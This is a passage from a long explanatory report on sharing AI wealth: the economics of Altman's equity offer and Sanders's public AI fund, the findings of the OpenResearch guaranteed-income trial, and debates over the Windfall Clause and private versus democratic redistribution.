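| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $130 billion | $383 | $15 | $19 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 | $103 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 | $1,029 |

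Altman's 5% stakes would pay very little unless AI companies grew enormously. To provide $1,000 per person a year at a 5% payout, the companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world's annual output. Sanders's version reaches $1,000 at today's prices, but that is far from a living income and depends on several assumptions.

The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. If Congress spent half the money on housing, the payment would be about $515. Because the average covers only the current year, the payment would rise and fall with the stock market. Alaska reduces these swings by averaging its fund's value over five years.

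Finding the cash would be harder than the press release suggests. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which Sanders expects to come from company dividends, though he has acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because the fund would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for it to receive that much. Nvidia currently pays about $24 billion a year, and the fund's half of that would come to $35 per American. If Nvidia paid out its entire profit at the October rate, each American would get $384, and Nvidia would have none of that profit left to invest.

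The fund could make up the difference by selling shares. Roll Call reports that this would not be allowed, but the bill's text says only that payments must not require a sale. LPE Project favours regular sales and argues that the public would still have plenty of influence because the stake is so large. That is roughly right at first. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its share of a typical company would fall from 50% to 41% after four years and 30% after ten. It would probably still be the largest shareholder, but it would need to find buyers for about $350 billion of AI shares in the first year.

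Investors might also value the companies less once the government had half the votes. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and could pay people about $720 each. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no purchase money because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income.

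### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company grows, yet it may also have to stop the company from releasing a dangerous product. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. News of Altman's offer came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware.

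How much a public stake would discourage regulation depends heavily on its size. If regulators delayed a model and OpenAI lost 10% of its value, or $85 billion, the government's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is less than the government spends in a day. A loss of that size would seldom sway a regulator by itself, though an administration that had boasted about the stake might still dislike seeing it fall. Under Sanders's plan, a 10% fall across the industry would lose the fund $700 billion and cut a $1,029 payment by $103, which might turn many voters against strict regulation.

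Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, which partly answers the objection. Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if every household owned a share of that company.

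Competition could suffer as well. A government with shares in OpenAI but not in Google might favour OpenAI when awarding contracts or approving mergers. If every leading company contributed, as Altman suggested, the government would have less reason to prefer one of them, but it would still profit from protecting them all against start-ups, foreign rivals and free models that anyone can download.

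Shares can also give an administration too much control. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If government appointees had held half of Anthropic's votes and several seats on its board, they might have been able to reverse that decision. The commission's duty to promote public safety wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since its members could have decided that national security required it.

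Norway largely avoids these conflicts because its fund invests abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. An American fund could reduce the conflicts by holding non-voting shares or by investing much more widely. If AI companies made up a tenth of the fund, a 10% fall in their value would cost it only 1%. In its April paper, OpenAI envisaged diversified investments of this kind, but a fund given AI shares would have to sell them first.

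A non-voting fund would leave executives and private shareholders in charge of the technology, which LPE Project and Sanders want to avoid. They have good reason to want public control, but the government doesn't need shares to get it. Congress can give a regulator the power to block dangerous models without making the regulator's budget or the public's income depend on the companies' success, and a fund could then concentrate on paying people.

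### Support for the 50% plan and the case against it

Gizmodo reported that the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about a plan to require large AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 69% supported the plan, and 64% did when another version of the question named Sanders. The small drop suggests that the answers reflected more than people's opinion of him.

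Respondents' answers on other subjects are harder to reconcile with support for government ownership. Only 30% trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model was safe, yet 81% wanted it to have the power to block risky releases. Many people may support public ownership simply because they like the idea of taking something valuable from big technology companies. Pension savers also own shares in those companies, and support might fall if a question reminded people that their own stakes would be halved. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also mentions the effect of survey wording and objections that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment.

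The simplest libertarian argument is about property rights. Investors bought their shares legally, and the government would take half of them without paying. Sanders replies in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so the wealth must benefit humanity. AI companies did train their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, art and code, usually without paying for it, which gives the public a reasonable claim to some compensation.

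The argument doesn't obviously justify 50%, or this list of companies. A firm that makes chips or industrial robots may have used none of that material. And if all of humanity contributed, it is odd that only Americans would be paid. A Nigerian novelist whose books helped train a model would receive nothing, while an American who had never published a word would get the same as any other American.

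A more practical reason to take shares is that the public could benefit before AI companies make profits. But this reason would equally support a smaller levy, or one that rose slowly enough for companies to keep raising money.

### Where the proposals stand

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, had not become law by early December 2026, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though Sanders or an ally could reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it passed.

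The voluntary plan has no bill. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July, and no AI company is publicly known to have handed over shares under Altman's proposal since then.

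## What the OpenResearch trial of $1,000 a month found

The study that Altman asked for in 2016 offers evidence about what people do with a regular payment, which his equity fund and Sanders's bill can't offer because neither has paid anyone. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits working with OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month, while 2,000 similar people received $50 a month. The larger payments led people to spend more and work somewhat less, and made them feel better for about a year.

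### How the trial worked

The participants were between 21 and 40 years old and lived in northern Illinois or north central Texas, in places ranging from Chicago and Dallas to rural counties. To qualify, their household income in 2019 could not exceed three times the federal poverty line. Average household income was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40%, as Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). About 58% of participants had a job when they enrolled, and 57% had children at home.

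Most participants (87%) joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, so they didn't apply with $1,000 in mind. Another 12% saw an advertisement in an app for checking food stamp balances, and 1% saw one on Facebook or Instagram. The organisers turned away people who received certain disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because they might have lost that support if their income rose. Illinois passed a law to protect participants' other benefits, including food stamps and help with child care, but Texas protected fewer benefits. Compared with similar low-income Americans, the people who enrolled were slightly more likely to be women, to rent their homes and to have a degree.

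All 3,000 participants began on $50 a month. Once everyone had enrolled, a lottery gave each a one-in-three chance of receiving $1,000 a month instead. Holding the lottery late reduced the chance that people who lost interest in the first few months would distort the comparison.

The lottery matters because people's lives change for many reasons besides cash. Employment among the recipients of $1,000 a month rose from 58% at enrolment, when the pandemic had put many people out of work, to 72% by the end, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Among people who got $50, it rose from 59% to 74%, so the rise among the recipients doesn't show that the money helped them find jobs. Since chance alone decided who got more, the two groups should have fared about equally well without the extra money, and the gap between them is the best estimate of its effect.

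Few participants dropped out, which matters because dropout can skew a trial's results, especially if people on $50 leave sooner. About 97% of participants answered the main survey after 18 months of payments and 96% after 30 months, when the two groups' response rates differed by only about three percentage points. Vivalt and colleagues also had people record their days in a phone app and, with permission, looked up college records, credit reports and the earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance agencies.

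### Who paid and who controlled the analysis

The payments came to almost $40 million, of which $36 million went to the 1,000 people on the higher amount. OpenAI provided $24 million of the total through OpenResearch, according to Baggott (2024), in *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) attributes more than $20 million to Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit together, so the $24 million may include Altman's own gift, which Inside Philanthropy puts at $14 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* lists gifts from other technology founders, including $15 million from Jack Dorsey of Twitter and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij of the software company GitLab. Research grants, including public money from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, helped pay for the surveys and analysis.

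Altman chaired OpenResearch during the trial. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, told Fortune (2024) that he had "given us total independence". OpenResearch's *About us* page lists him as one of three board members, alongside Rhodes and the chief operating officer.

Several arrangements would have made it hard for a donor to shape the results. The employment paper has six authors, four of whom work at universities, and interviewers from the University of Michigan ran the main surveys. The researchers also registered their planned analyses publicly, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their advisers included Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who would rather top up low wages. Many of the findings are also not what a promoter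 of basic income would have hoped for.

### How much less people worked

The latest revision of the employment paper, from January 2026, estimates that the larger payment reduced the share of participants with a job by 4.1 percentage points, their working time by one to two hours a week, and their yearly income, not counting the payments, by about $1,800.

The table gives the main estimates behind these figures. Each range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much chance in the lottery could have affected the result. Ranges calculated this way include the true effect about 95% of the time.

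| Outcome | Average in the $50 group | Effect of the larger payment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job (surveys and state records combined) | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Has a job (surveys only) | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to 0.1 |
| Has a job (state records only) | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours worked per week, with partner's | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
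| Yearly wages (surveys and state records combined) | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to $200 |
| Yearly household income (one survey question) | $48,200 | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

The estimated fall in employment depends heavily on the data source. State records don't rely on memory, but they miss many contractors and gig workers, and the researchers could match only about 70% of the people who had agreed to be matched. If the money had led people to swap regular jobs for gig work, the records would exaggerate the fall. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of such a shift and prefer the combined estimate.

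In the first version of their paper, in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues estimated that the payments reduced employment by 2.0 percentage points and income by $1,500. By September 2025 they had combined the surveys with state records, and the estimates had grown to 3.9 points and $1,800. Another revision put the income loss at about $2,000. Press coverage from 2024 therefore tends to understate how much less people worked, and so does OpenResearch's own summary of the employment results, which still gives a fall of about two points.

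Vivalt and colleagues calculated the $1,800 by adding the fall in wages, about $1,590, to much smaller falls in self-employment, gig work and other income. They also reduced the household figure in the table from $4,300 to about $3,200, because people seemed to overstate the loss when asked for one overall number. A household with a recipient got $11,400 a year more from the trial than one in the comparison group, so it lost about 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar and came out $8,200 ahead.

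The employment paper finds that most of the average drop of 1.3 hours a week came from people leaving their main job, rather than giving up a second one or trimming their hours. The result was closer to 32 people in every 1,000 going without a 40-hour job than to everyone working 16 minutes less each weekday. But Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, describes recipients who had been working 50 or 60 hours a week at more than one job, and a single father who cut his restaurant hours to be with his four-year-old son.

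The gap between the groups grew in the second year and narrowed towards the end, when recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, it was smaller still and no longer statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that cash doesn't push people out of work for good, but the estimates remained negative, and the data so far cover only a short period after the last payment.

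The fall in work seems larger for people in their twenties and for those without a degree, and people above the poverty line gave up more income than people below it. These comparisons involve fewer people and are much less certain than the overall results.

Partners worked less too. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the rest of the household earned about $1,700 less a year, and that partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job. Other household members were more likely to be in education or training, which might benefit them later.

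### Better jobs, study and new businesses

The payments did not lead recipients to better jobs, although supporters of guaranteed income often argue that a financial cushion lets people turn down bad jobs and wait for good ones. Recipients took longer to find work, with the average spell without a job lasting 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and they applied for fewer positions.

Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 features of people's jobs, including pay, benefits, training, stability and treatment by managers, into an index. They could rule out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which is tiny. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Ludden reports that one woman took a pay cut for a job with room to advance and now earns close to six figures, but such cases were rare.

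The money had no significant effect on education overall. People in their twenties seem to have studied a little more and older participants a little less, but chance could explain both results. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and keener on starting a business, but they weren't measurably more likely to start one. An increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible, and the estimated effect was highest in the third year. The businesses were small, such as T-shirt printing or a vending machine in a block of flats.

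Altman asked in 2016 whether people with a basic income would play video games or create new things. In the trial, recipients mostly had more leisure. The time diaries rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement.

Before seeing the results, economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research predicted the fall in work fairly accurately but were too optimistic about wages and education.

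### The benefits that faded

In the first year, recipients were happier with their lives than the comparison group. By the second year, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the comparison group, but that difference wasn't significant either.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) also found large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security, and no gain in mental health after the first year. Recipients used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, either by their own account or in blood tests and other clinical measures. The health of the children in their households didn't change either.

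Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, on a base of 31%. They may have learned of existing problems because they saw doctors more often, or people without a job may have been more willing to describe themselves as disabled. The difference was no longer significant by the last survey.

Sarah Miller, who led the health study, said in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) that governments wanting better health should start with policies that target health. An article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, calls the findings "ultimately sobering".

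The researchers aren't sure why the benefits faded. People may have got used to the money. Some also faced new costs, such as repairs to a car they could finally afford to buy.

Rising incomes may also have contributed. By the later surveys, average household income in the comparison group had reached $48,200, so $12,000 a year was about a quarter of a typical income, down from two-fifths.

### Where the money went

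Recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Some people who had been sharing homes could afford to move out on their own. Eva Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1% of the money went on things like gambling, smoking and alcohol.

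The payments left people's net worth about where it would have been without them, because their savings and other assets rose a little but so did their debts. Credit scores improved, while late payments and bankruptcies did not change. William Gale, the tax economist who questioned Altman's equity fund, thought that people were less likely to save cash than shares. The trial is consistent with people saving little of the cash they receive, but it can't show whether they would save more if given shares, because nobody received any.

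Vivalt and colleagues tried to trace each extra dollar. About 30 cents went to higher spending and 28 cents offset lower household earnings. Net worth barely changed, which left 44 cents unaccounted for. People usually forget some of their spending when they answer surveys, and correcting for the typical amount reduces the gap to 25 cents. Most of that probably went on purchases that recipients didn't report. The trial therefore shows how recipients' work changed much more clearly than it shows everything they bought.

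In a standard economic model, people try to spread their spending evenly over their lives. Someone who knew the payments would end after three years would therefore save about 90% of the money and spend only about $95 a month more. Recipients instead treated the cash as current income, which is perhaps unsurprising for young people who were behind on their bills or needed a car.

### Children and politics

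More than 4,000 children lived in participants' households. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents on the larger payment spent 12.6% more on things for their children and supervised them more closely. Their overall parenting scores improved slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the poorest parents' scores improved most.

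The children showed no clear benefit. Their attendance, discipline and progress through school were similar to those in the comparison group. Parents who received the payments reported more stress and behavioural problems in their children, especially in girls and those aged five and over. These parents might have noticed more problems because they supervised their children more closely, but Krause and colleagues can't rule out that the children really were worse off. The payments had no detectable effect on how many children people had.

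*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments had no effect on voter turnout and almost none on political preferences or trust in government, even though richer Americans vote more and tend to hold more conservative economic views. If anything, recipients came to see work as more important, and some became more supportive of work requirements for government aid.

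The money was a private gift, however. A yearly dividend that Congress could raise or cut might change people's politics far more, because their votes could affect its size.

### How other trials compare

Most other American trials have paid less or stopped sooner. Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month from soon after their child's birth, and gave another 600 mothers $20 a month. It found no effect on whether the mothers worked or on the children's development or health up to age four. Chelsea Eats, in Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic. Families who received the money were less likely to say their children didn't have enough food, and the programme had no significant effect on work.

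These results are consistent with OpenResearch's. If the effect on employment is proportional to the size of the payment, the difference between $333 and $20 should reduce employment by about 1.4 percentage points. A trial with 1,000 mothers could easily miss an effect that small, since OpenResearch's trial had more than twice as many people and its estimate still has a standard error of 1.7 points.

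Surveys of the whole field give a more favourable picture. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty were randomised trials with published results on employment, and on average the cash raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave the money to at least 500 people, and small trials often produce large effects in either direction by chance.

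The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further, concluding from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. But its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment, and a rise among recipients does not by itself show that cash was the cause. Employment among OpenResearch's recipients rose by 14 percentage points, for example, but would probably have risen more without the money.

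OpenResearch's trial deserves more weight than most of these pilots because it was large, lasted three years and lost few participants. It is still one trial in two states, and its data are consistent with an effect on employment of anywhere from one to seven percentage points.

### Whether the fall in work was a loss

Critics say the programme cost $12,000 per person each year, reduced work and produced little of lasting value. FEE, a free-market group, calls the results "underwhelming" and points out that the extra free time didn't go into creative work, new businesses, community life or children. Strain told Ludden that work is a more promising basis for society than giving poor people a government cheque. He fears that a permanent payment would speed up the long decline in employment among some groups.

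Supporters answer that people used money they could have spent elsewhere to get some free time. Vivalt told Baggott that she made no judgment about people choosing leisure, and that the choice shows what they actually want. In its *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024), OpenResearch emphasises flexibility and the freedom to make one's own decisions, but accepts that $1,000 a month can't fix chronic illness, a lack of child care or high rents. The head of UpTogether, a nonprofit that runs guaranteed income programmes, complained in Fortune that reporters and pundits had drawn the wrong lesson from the study.

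The two sides mostly accept the same numbers but disagree about how to value an hour of leisure. Recipients who chose an hour of leisure valued it more than the wage they gave up. Taxpayers lose some revenue when recipients earn less, but Vivalt and colleagues estimate this loss at only about four cents per dollar paid out, because low earners pay little tax.

The critics' best evidence is that recipients did not report being more satisfied with their lives after the first year. One would expect them to if more time and choice had made a large difference. Supporters can reply that people adapt to almost anything, and that a family with a home of its own is better off even if its members rate their happiness the same as before. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the supporters' claim hard to test.

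The variety of people's needs also helps to explain why so few outcomes changed much. Ludden reports that, as people enrolled, Rhodes heard from one who couldn't afford a cosmetology licence, another whose phone had just been cut off over an unpaid bill and a third who couldn't afford to replace a car lost in an accident. Giving everybody a licence would have increased the number of licence-holders more than cash did, but it would have been useless to most participants. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and of the Economic Security Project, told Ludden that a guaranteed income "will not work alone". He suggests starting with payments that begin automatically when unemployment rises.

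### A trial that began in the pandemic

The $1,000 payments began in November 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal relief cheques and a larger child tax credit soon reached many people in both groups. This aid didn't depend on the lottery, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, but it may have changed how much difference another $1,000 made. Families might have needed the money less if they had just received a relief cheque, or more if their child's school had closed.

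Vivalt and colleagues reduce the problem by giving more weight to later data. In the main surveys, answers from spring and summer 2023 count for 70% of each result and those from 2022 for 30%. By 2023 the emergency was largely over, wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly and jobs were easier to find.

The benefits that faded are harder to interpret because everyone started at the same time. The first year of the $1,000 payments was also the worst year of the pandemic, so the trial can't show whether the early gains came from the novelty of the money or from the unusual value of cash in a crisis. If the crisis explains the gains, payments might help most during a sudden wave of layoffs, including one caused by AI.

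### What it cannot show about a basic income funded by AI

The recipients knew the money would stop after three years. Someone promised payments for life might quit a job that a temporary recipient would keep, or start a long degree that three years of payments wouldn't cover. The trial can't show which response would be more common, and Strain's fear about permanent payments remains untested.

The trial also covered only people under about 40 with low incomes. A basic income would go to everyone, including people with savings who could more easily afford to stop work. The larger income losses among participants above the poverty line suggest that a universal payment might reduce work more than this one did, though those participants were not rich.

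Donors and nonprofits paid for the trial, so nobody's taxes rose. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year, nearly as much as Altman hoped his taxes on companies and land would raise after ten years. Those taxes would lower the value of some people's shares and homes. The trial measured only what happened to the people who received money. A full account of a basic income also has to include the owners' losses and any change in how much they invest.

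The trial's thousand recipients, spread across 19 counties, were too few to change rents or wages. If every tenant in Chicago had another $1,000 a month, landlords could raise rents and take some of the benefit. If millions of people cut their hours, employers might have to raise pay, which would help those who kept working. Extra spending could also create jobs. Vivalt and colleagues leave these effects to future research, and a larger trial of the same kind couldn't measure them unless whole towns took part.

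Above all, the trial took place while employers were hiring. Most recipients received the money on top of a wage, a partner's earnings or other income. If AI eliminated a $40,000 job and no other work was available, $12,000 a year would replace 30% of the lost pay. Strain's alternative, a subsidy that makes up the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at $25,000, wouldn't help if no such job existed.

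A fall in employment is a loss while the economy needs people's work, but it would matter much less if machines could do that work cheaply. The lack of any lasting gain in wellbeing would then be the more worrying finding. But participants could choose how much to work, so the trial offers little evidence about how people would feel without that choice.

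## Whether private sharing schemes displace democratic redistribution

Donors decided how much the OpenResearch trial would pay, to whom and for how long. A recipient who still needed the money in November 2023 could not demand another month of it or vote for someone who would provide it. That is acceptable in an experiment, but critics fear that the same arrangement could become the normal way to share the gains from AI, replacing democratic redistribution, in which elected governments move income through taxes and spending.

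### The argument against relying on donors

The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude. A rich donor uses private money to shape public life without answering to voters. The donor often gets a tax deduction, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost.

The Windfall Clause could cost the government a very large amount of tax revenue. In today's economy, a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product ($2.56 trillion) would owe $268 billion under the illustrative formula. If all of its profit were taxable in the United States and the distributor counted as an American charity, the company could deduct most of the donation from its taxable income, cutting its federal tax bill by roughly $50 billion. Nearly a fifth of the donation would therefore be money that Congress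 could otherwise have spent. O'Keefe and colleagues leave aside whether a government could tax windfall profits without allowing the deduction.

Donors also choose the amount, timing and purpose of their gifts, and they can change their minds. OpenAI gave up its profit cap before the nonprofit had received any large sum from it, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors decide how quickly to spend its fortune.

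Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can damage equality even when it does good. People who depend on a donor have reason to please that donor, and a donor who attaches conditions may be treating adults as if they couldn't judge their own interests. Unconditional cash avoids the second problem, but people who live on it still depend on whoever pays.

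The Windfall Clause report is inconsistent about whether a windfall payment would be a gift or a debt. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the public has heavily subsidised AI by paying for basic research and educating engineers, so it seems appropriate for the public to recoup some of that investment. Elsewhere they call signing the Clause "supererogatory", meaning beyond what duty requires. But if the public paid for part of the technology, a firm that shares the profits is at least partly repaying a debt.

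Finally, critics claim that private offers weaken the demand for taxes and regulation, because people who expect companies to share may not press governments to require it. Evidence can support or undermine this causal claim. The objections about power and dependence would stand even if private giving had no effect on taxes.

Some critics apply the argument to AI. In a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people trying to build AGI use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability, while their work centralises power. If they are right, a debate about how to divide the profits comes too late, because it assumes that these companies should build the technology.

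Reich would keep foundations, which he thinks can justify their privileges by paying for long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. The OpenResearch trial fits that description well, but a permanent income for hundreds of millions of people would not be an experiment, and its recipients would need to know that it would continue.

### What the Windfall Clause report says about taxes

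O'Keefe and colleagues themselves provide some of the best support for the critics. They suggest that one reason for a firm to sign is that governments may then be less likely to tax it "excessively". They add that people who expect to benefit from the firm's success might press politicians to leave it alone, and that seizing a firm that had promised to share its profits worldwide would anger other countries. A critic would say the Clause turns the public and foreign governments into the firm's defenders.

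O'Keefe and colleagues also explain why a firm with good prospects might still sign the Windfall Clause. If AI caused mass unemployment and made one firm enormously rich, governments might well tax that firm heavily or take it over. To the extent that the Clause "merely replaces taxation", they write, a signatory improves its reputation at no additional cost. If the firm donates $100 billion that a government would otherwise have taken in tax, shareholders pay the same amount and the firm gets the credit. The public may also get the same amount, but voters lose the power to decide how to spend it. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that making this trade in advance could be bad policy, because nobody would yet know what the economy would look like.

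Other passages in the report make it hard to read the Clause as a plan to avoid taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues write that democratic measures are often more legitimate than private ones, and that firms might comply better with a tax because states have more power than charities. They don't intend the Clause as a substitute for taxation, and a private contract couldn't override a tax. They are "not very confident" that firms should, all things considered, adopt the Clause.

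They also tentatively recommend that an appropriate tax replace the donation, so that a firm doesn't pay twice. A well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy would qualify, but a poorly designed national tax would not if the Clause was already working well around the world. This distinction would be difficult to write into a contract, so they suggest that a signatory could petition an independent global body to decide whether a particular tax should replace some or all of its donation.

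That body could not stop a government from collecting its tax. It would only decide whether the firm also owed the donation. If Congress charged the firm in the earlier example a new tax of $268 billion and the body released it from the Clause, the firm would pay only the tax. Otherwise it would pay both the tax and the donation, a total of $536 billion, or about 21% of its profit. Voters would keep the power to tax, but unelected judges would have to decide the political question of whether an elected government had designed its tax well.

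The rule could also create new opponents of taxation. If the body released the firm, every dollar Congress raised would be a dollar less for the Clause's recipients, most of whom would live in other countries. The firm could then lobby against the tax on behalf of the world's poor, and it might be right that the tax would leave them worse off.

### The case for a contract

The main defence of the Clause is its political feasibility. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues did not expect any government to tax AI profits and spread the money around the world, but they thought companies might at least discuss a voluntary promise. A company has more control over its donations than over its taxes, and it gets more public credit for donating.

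Critics can answer that the contract has proved no easier to achieve, since no AI company had publicly signed one by December 2026. Governments have meanwhile shown they can cooperate on company taxes, as when more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum. But under that agreement each government keeps the money it collects, and the United States later negotiated an exemption for its multinationals. A tax whose proceeds went to the whole world still looks remote.

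The second defence is that a firm that had already earned a windfall could spend huge sums fighting a new tax, so O'Keefe and colleagues want it to commit beforehand. Critics can reply that governments can act early too. Congress could enact the illustrative formula's brackets now. Nvidia would owe about $1.3 billion a year at its October 2026 rate of profit, and hardly any other company would owe anything.

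A defender of the Clause would point out that a later Congress could repeal the tax by a simple majority, under pressure from the richest company in history, whereas the company couldn't change a contract without the other party's consent. But OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to remove the profit cap. An independent distributor might be harder to persuade, though a firm that rich could try to win over the distributor's managers.

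O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a fight between such a firm and an angry public would waste resources whoever won, and that a settlement in advance would avoid it. They want people to renegotiate the social contract while conditions are calm, before some are much richer and others resent them. Their argument gives too little weight to what political conflict achieves. Strikes, protests and hard-fought elections helped to produce many of the taxes and social programmes in rich countries today. A calm negotiation in the 2020s would also leave out people who don't yet know that AI will cost them their jobs. But those people may have more bargaining power now than later, because employers still need their labour. Huang and Manning give the same reason for spreading ownership early.

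Another defence is that the best charities do more good per dollar than governments. O'Keefe and colleagues note that if governments spent windfall money better, the distributor could pass it on to them. They also acknowledge that judgments about what is good are politically contentious. A distributor might calculate that mosquito nets in Malawi save more lives than a new hospital in Ohio. Voters in Ohio could accept the calculation and still believe that their government owes them the hospital. In a democracy, they are entitled to decide how to use their own country's taxes. However, people in Malawi have no vote in American elections, even if an American company's AI has put them out of work.

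### Votes at home and losses abroad

A tax passed by Congress would be democratic for the roughly 4% of the world's people who live in the United States, but everyone else would have no vote on the tax and no right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that the companies that earn a windfall will probably be based in wealthy countries, so national taxes would mostly redistribute money within those countries. Other governments would have to find their own ways to tax the profits, and some would fail.

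If the United States collected $268 billion and divided it among 340 million Americans, each would get about $790. If it divided the money among the world's eight billion people, each would get about $34. The smaller payment could still do more good, because it would raise the income of someone who lives on $1,000 a year by 3.4%, while $790 would raise the income of an American who earns $50,000 by 1.6%.

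The Clause could therefore give money to billions of people whom American democracy ignores, but it would not automatically give them a say in how that money is distributed. If the distributor held the elections that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, a farmer in Malawi might have more say over its donations than over anything Congress could pass. Without those elections, the farmer might receive money but would depend on the decisions of a foreign charity.

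*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) helps to explain why the same voluntary promise might be good for some countries and bad for others. It models a firm that can restrain itself, activists who can boycott the firm and, in some versions, a government regulator. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation benefits the activists, who keep up their boycott in the hope of forcing the firm to act. When there is a regulator, the firm benefits instead, because it can restrain itself a little to prevent the government from doing more.

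The United States can tax and regulate its AI companies, so American campaigners have reason to distrust a voluntary offer. A small country that buys AI from abroad has much less power over the companies, and a promise to share may be the most its citizens can get. The critics' argument is therefore stronger in the countries where AI companies have their headquarters than in those that would benefit most from a global scheme.

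### Sharing the profits but not the control

The Windfall Clause would share money from AI without sharing control over it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that it could worsen an undesirable imbalance of power between the firms and everyone else. They largely avoid the question of who should control advanced AI and begin from the more modest premise that everyone should share in its benefits, but they insist that people outside the firm should decide who gets the money.

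The two questions are hard to separate completely. Whoever runs the firm decides what to build, which customers to serve and how much profit to reinvest, and those decisions determine how much money there is to share. A firm could pay everything it owed while selling AI that weakened trade unions or helped governments watch their citizens.

Under the Sovereign Automation Fund, which the report discusses as an alternative, a government or nonprofit would buy stock in AI companies and give some group of people, perhaps everyone in the world, dividends and voting rights that they could not sell. O'Keefe and colleagues see several obstacles. Buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and a fund that managed stakes in several rivals could break competition law. Many companies could also use a "poison pill", a defence that makes it very costly for one buyer to acquire more than a set share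 of the company, often only 10% to 15%. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders' special voting shares rule out a takeover.

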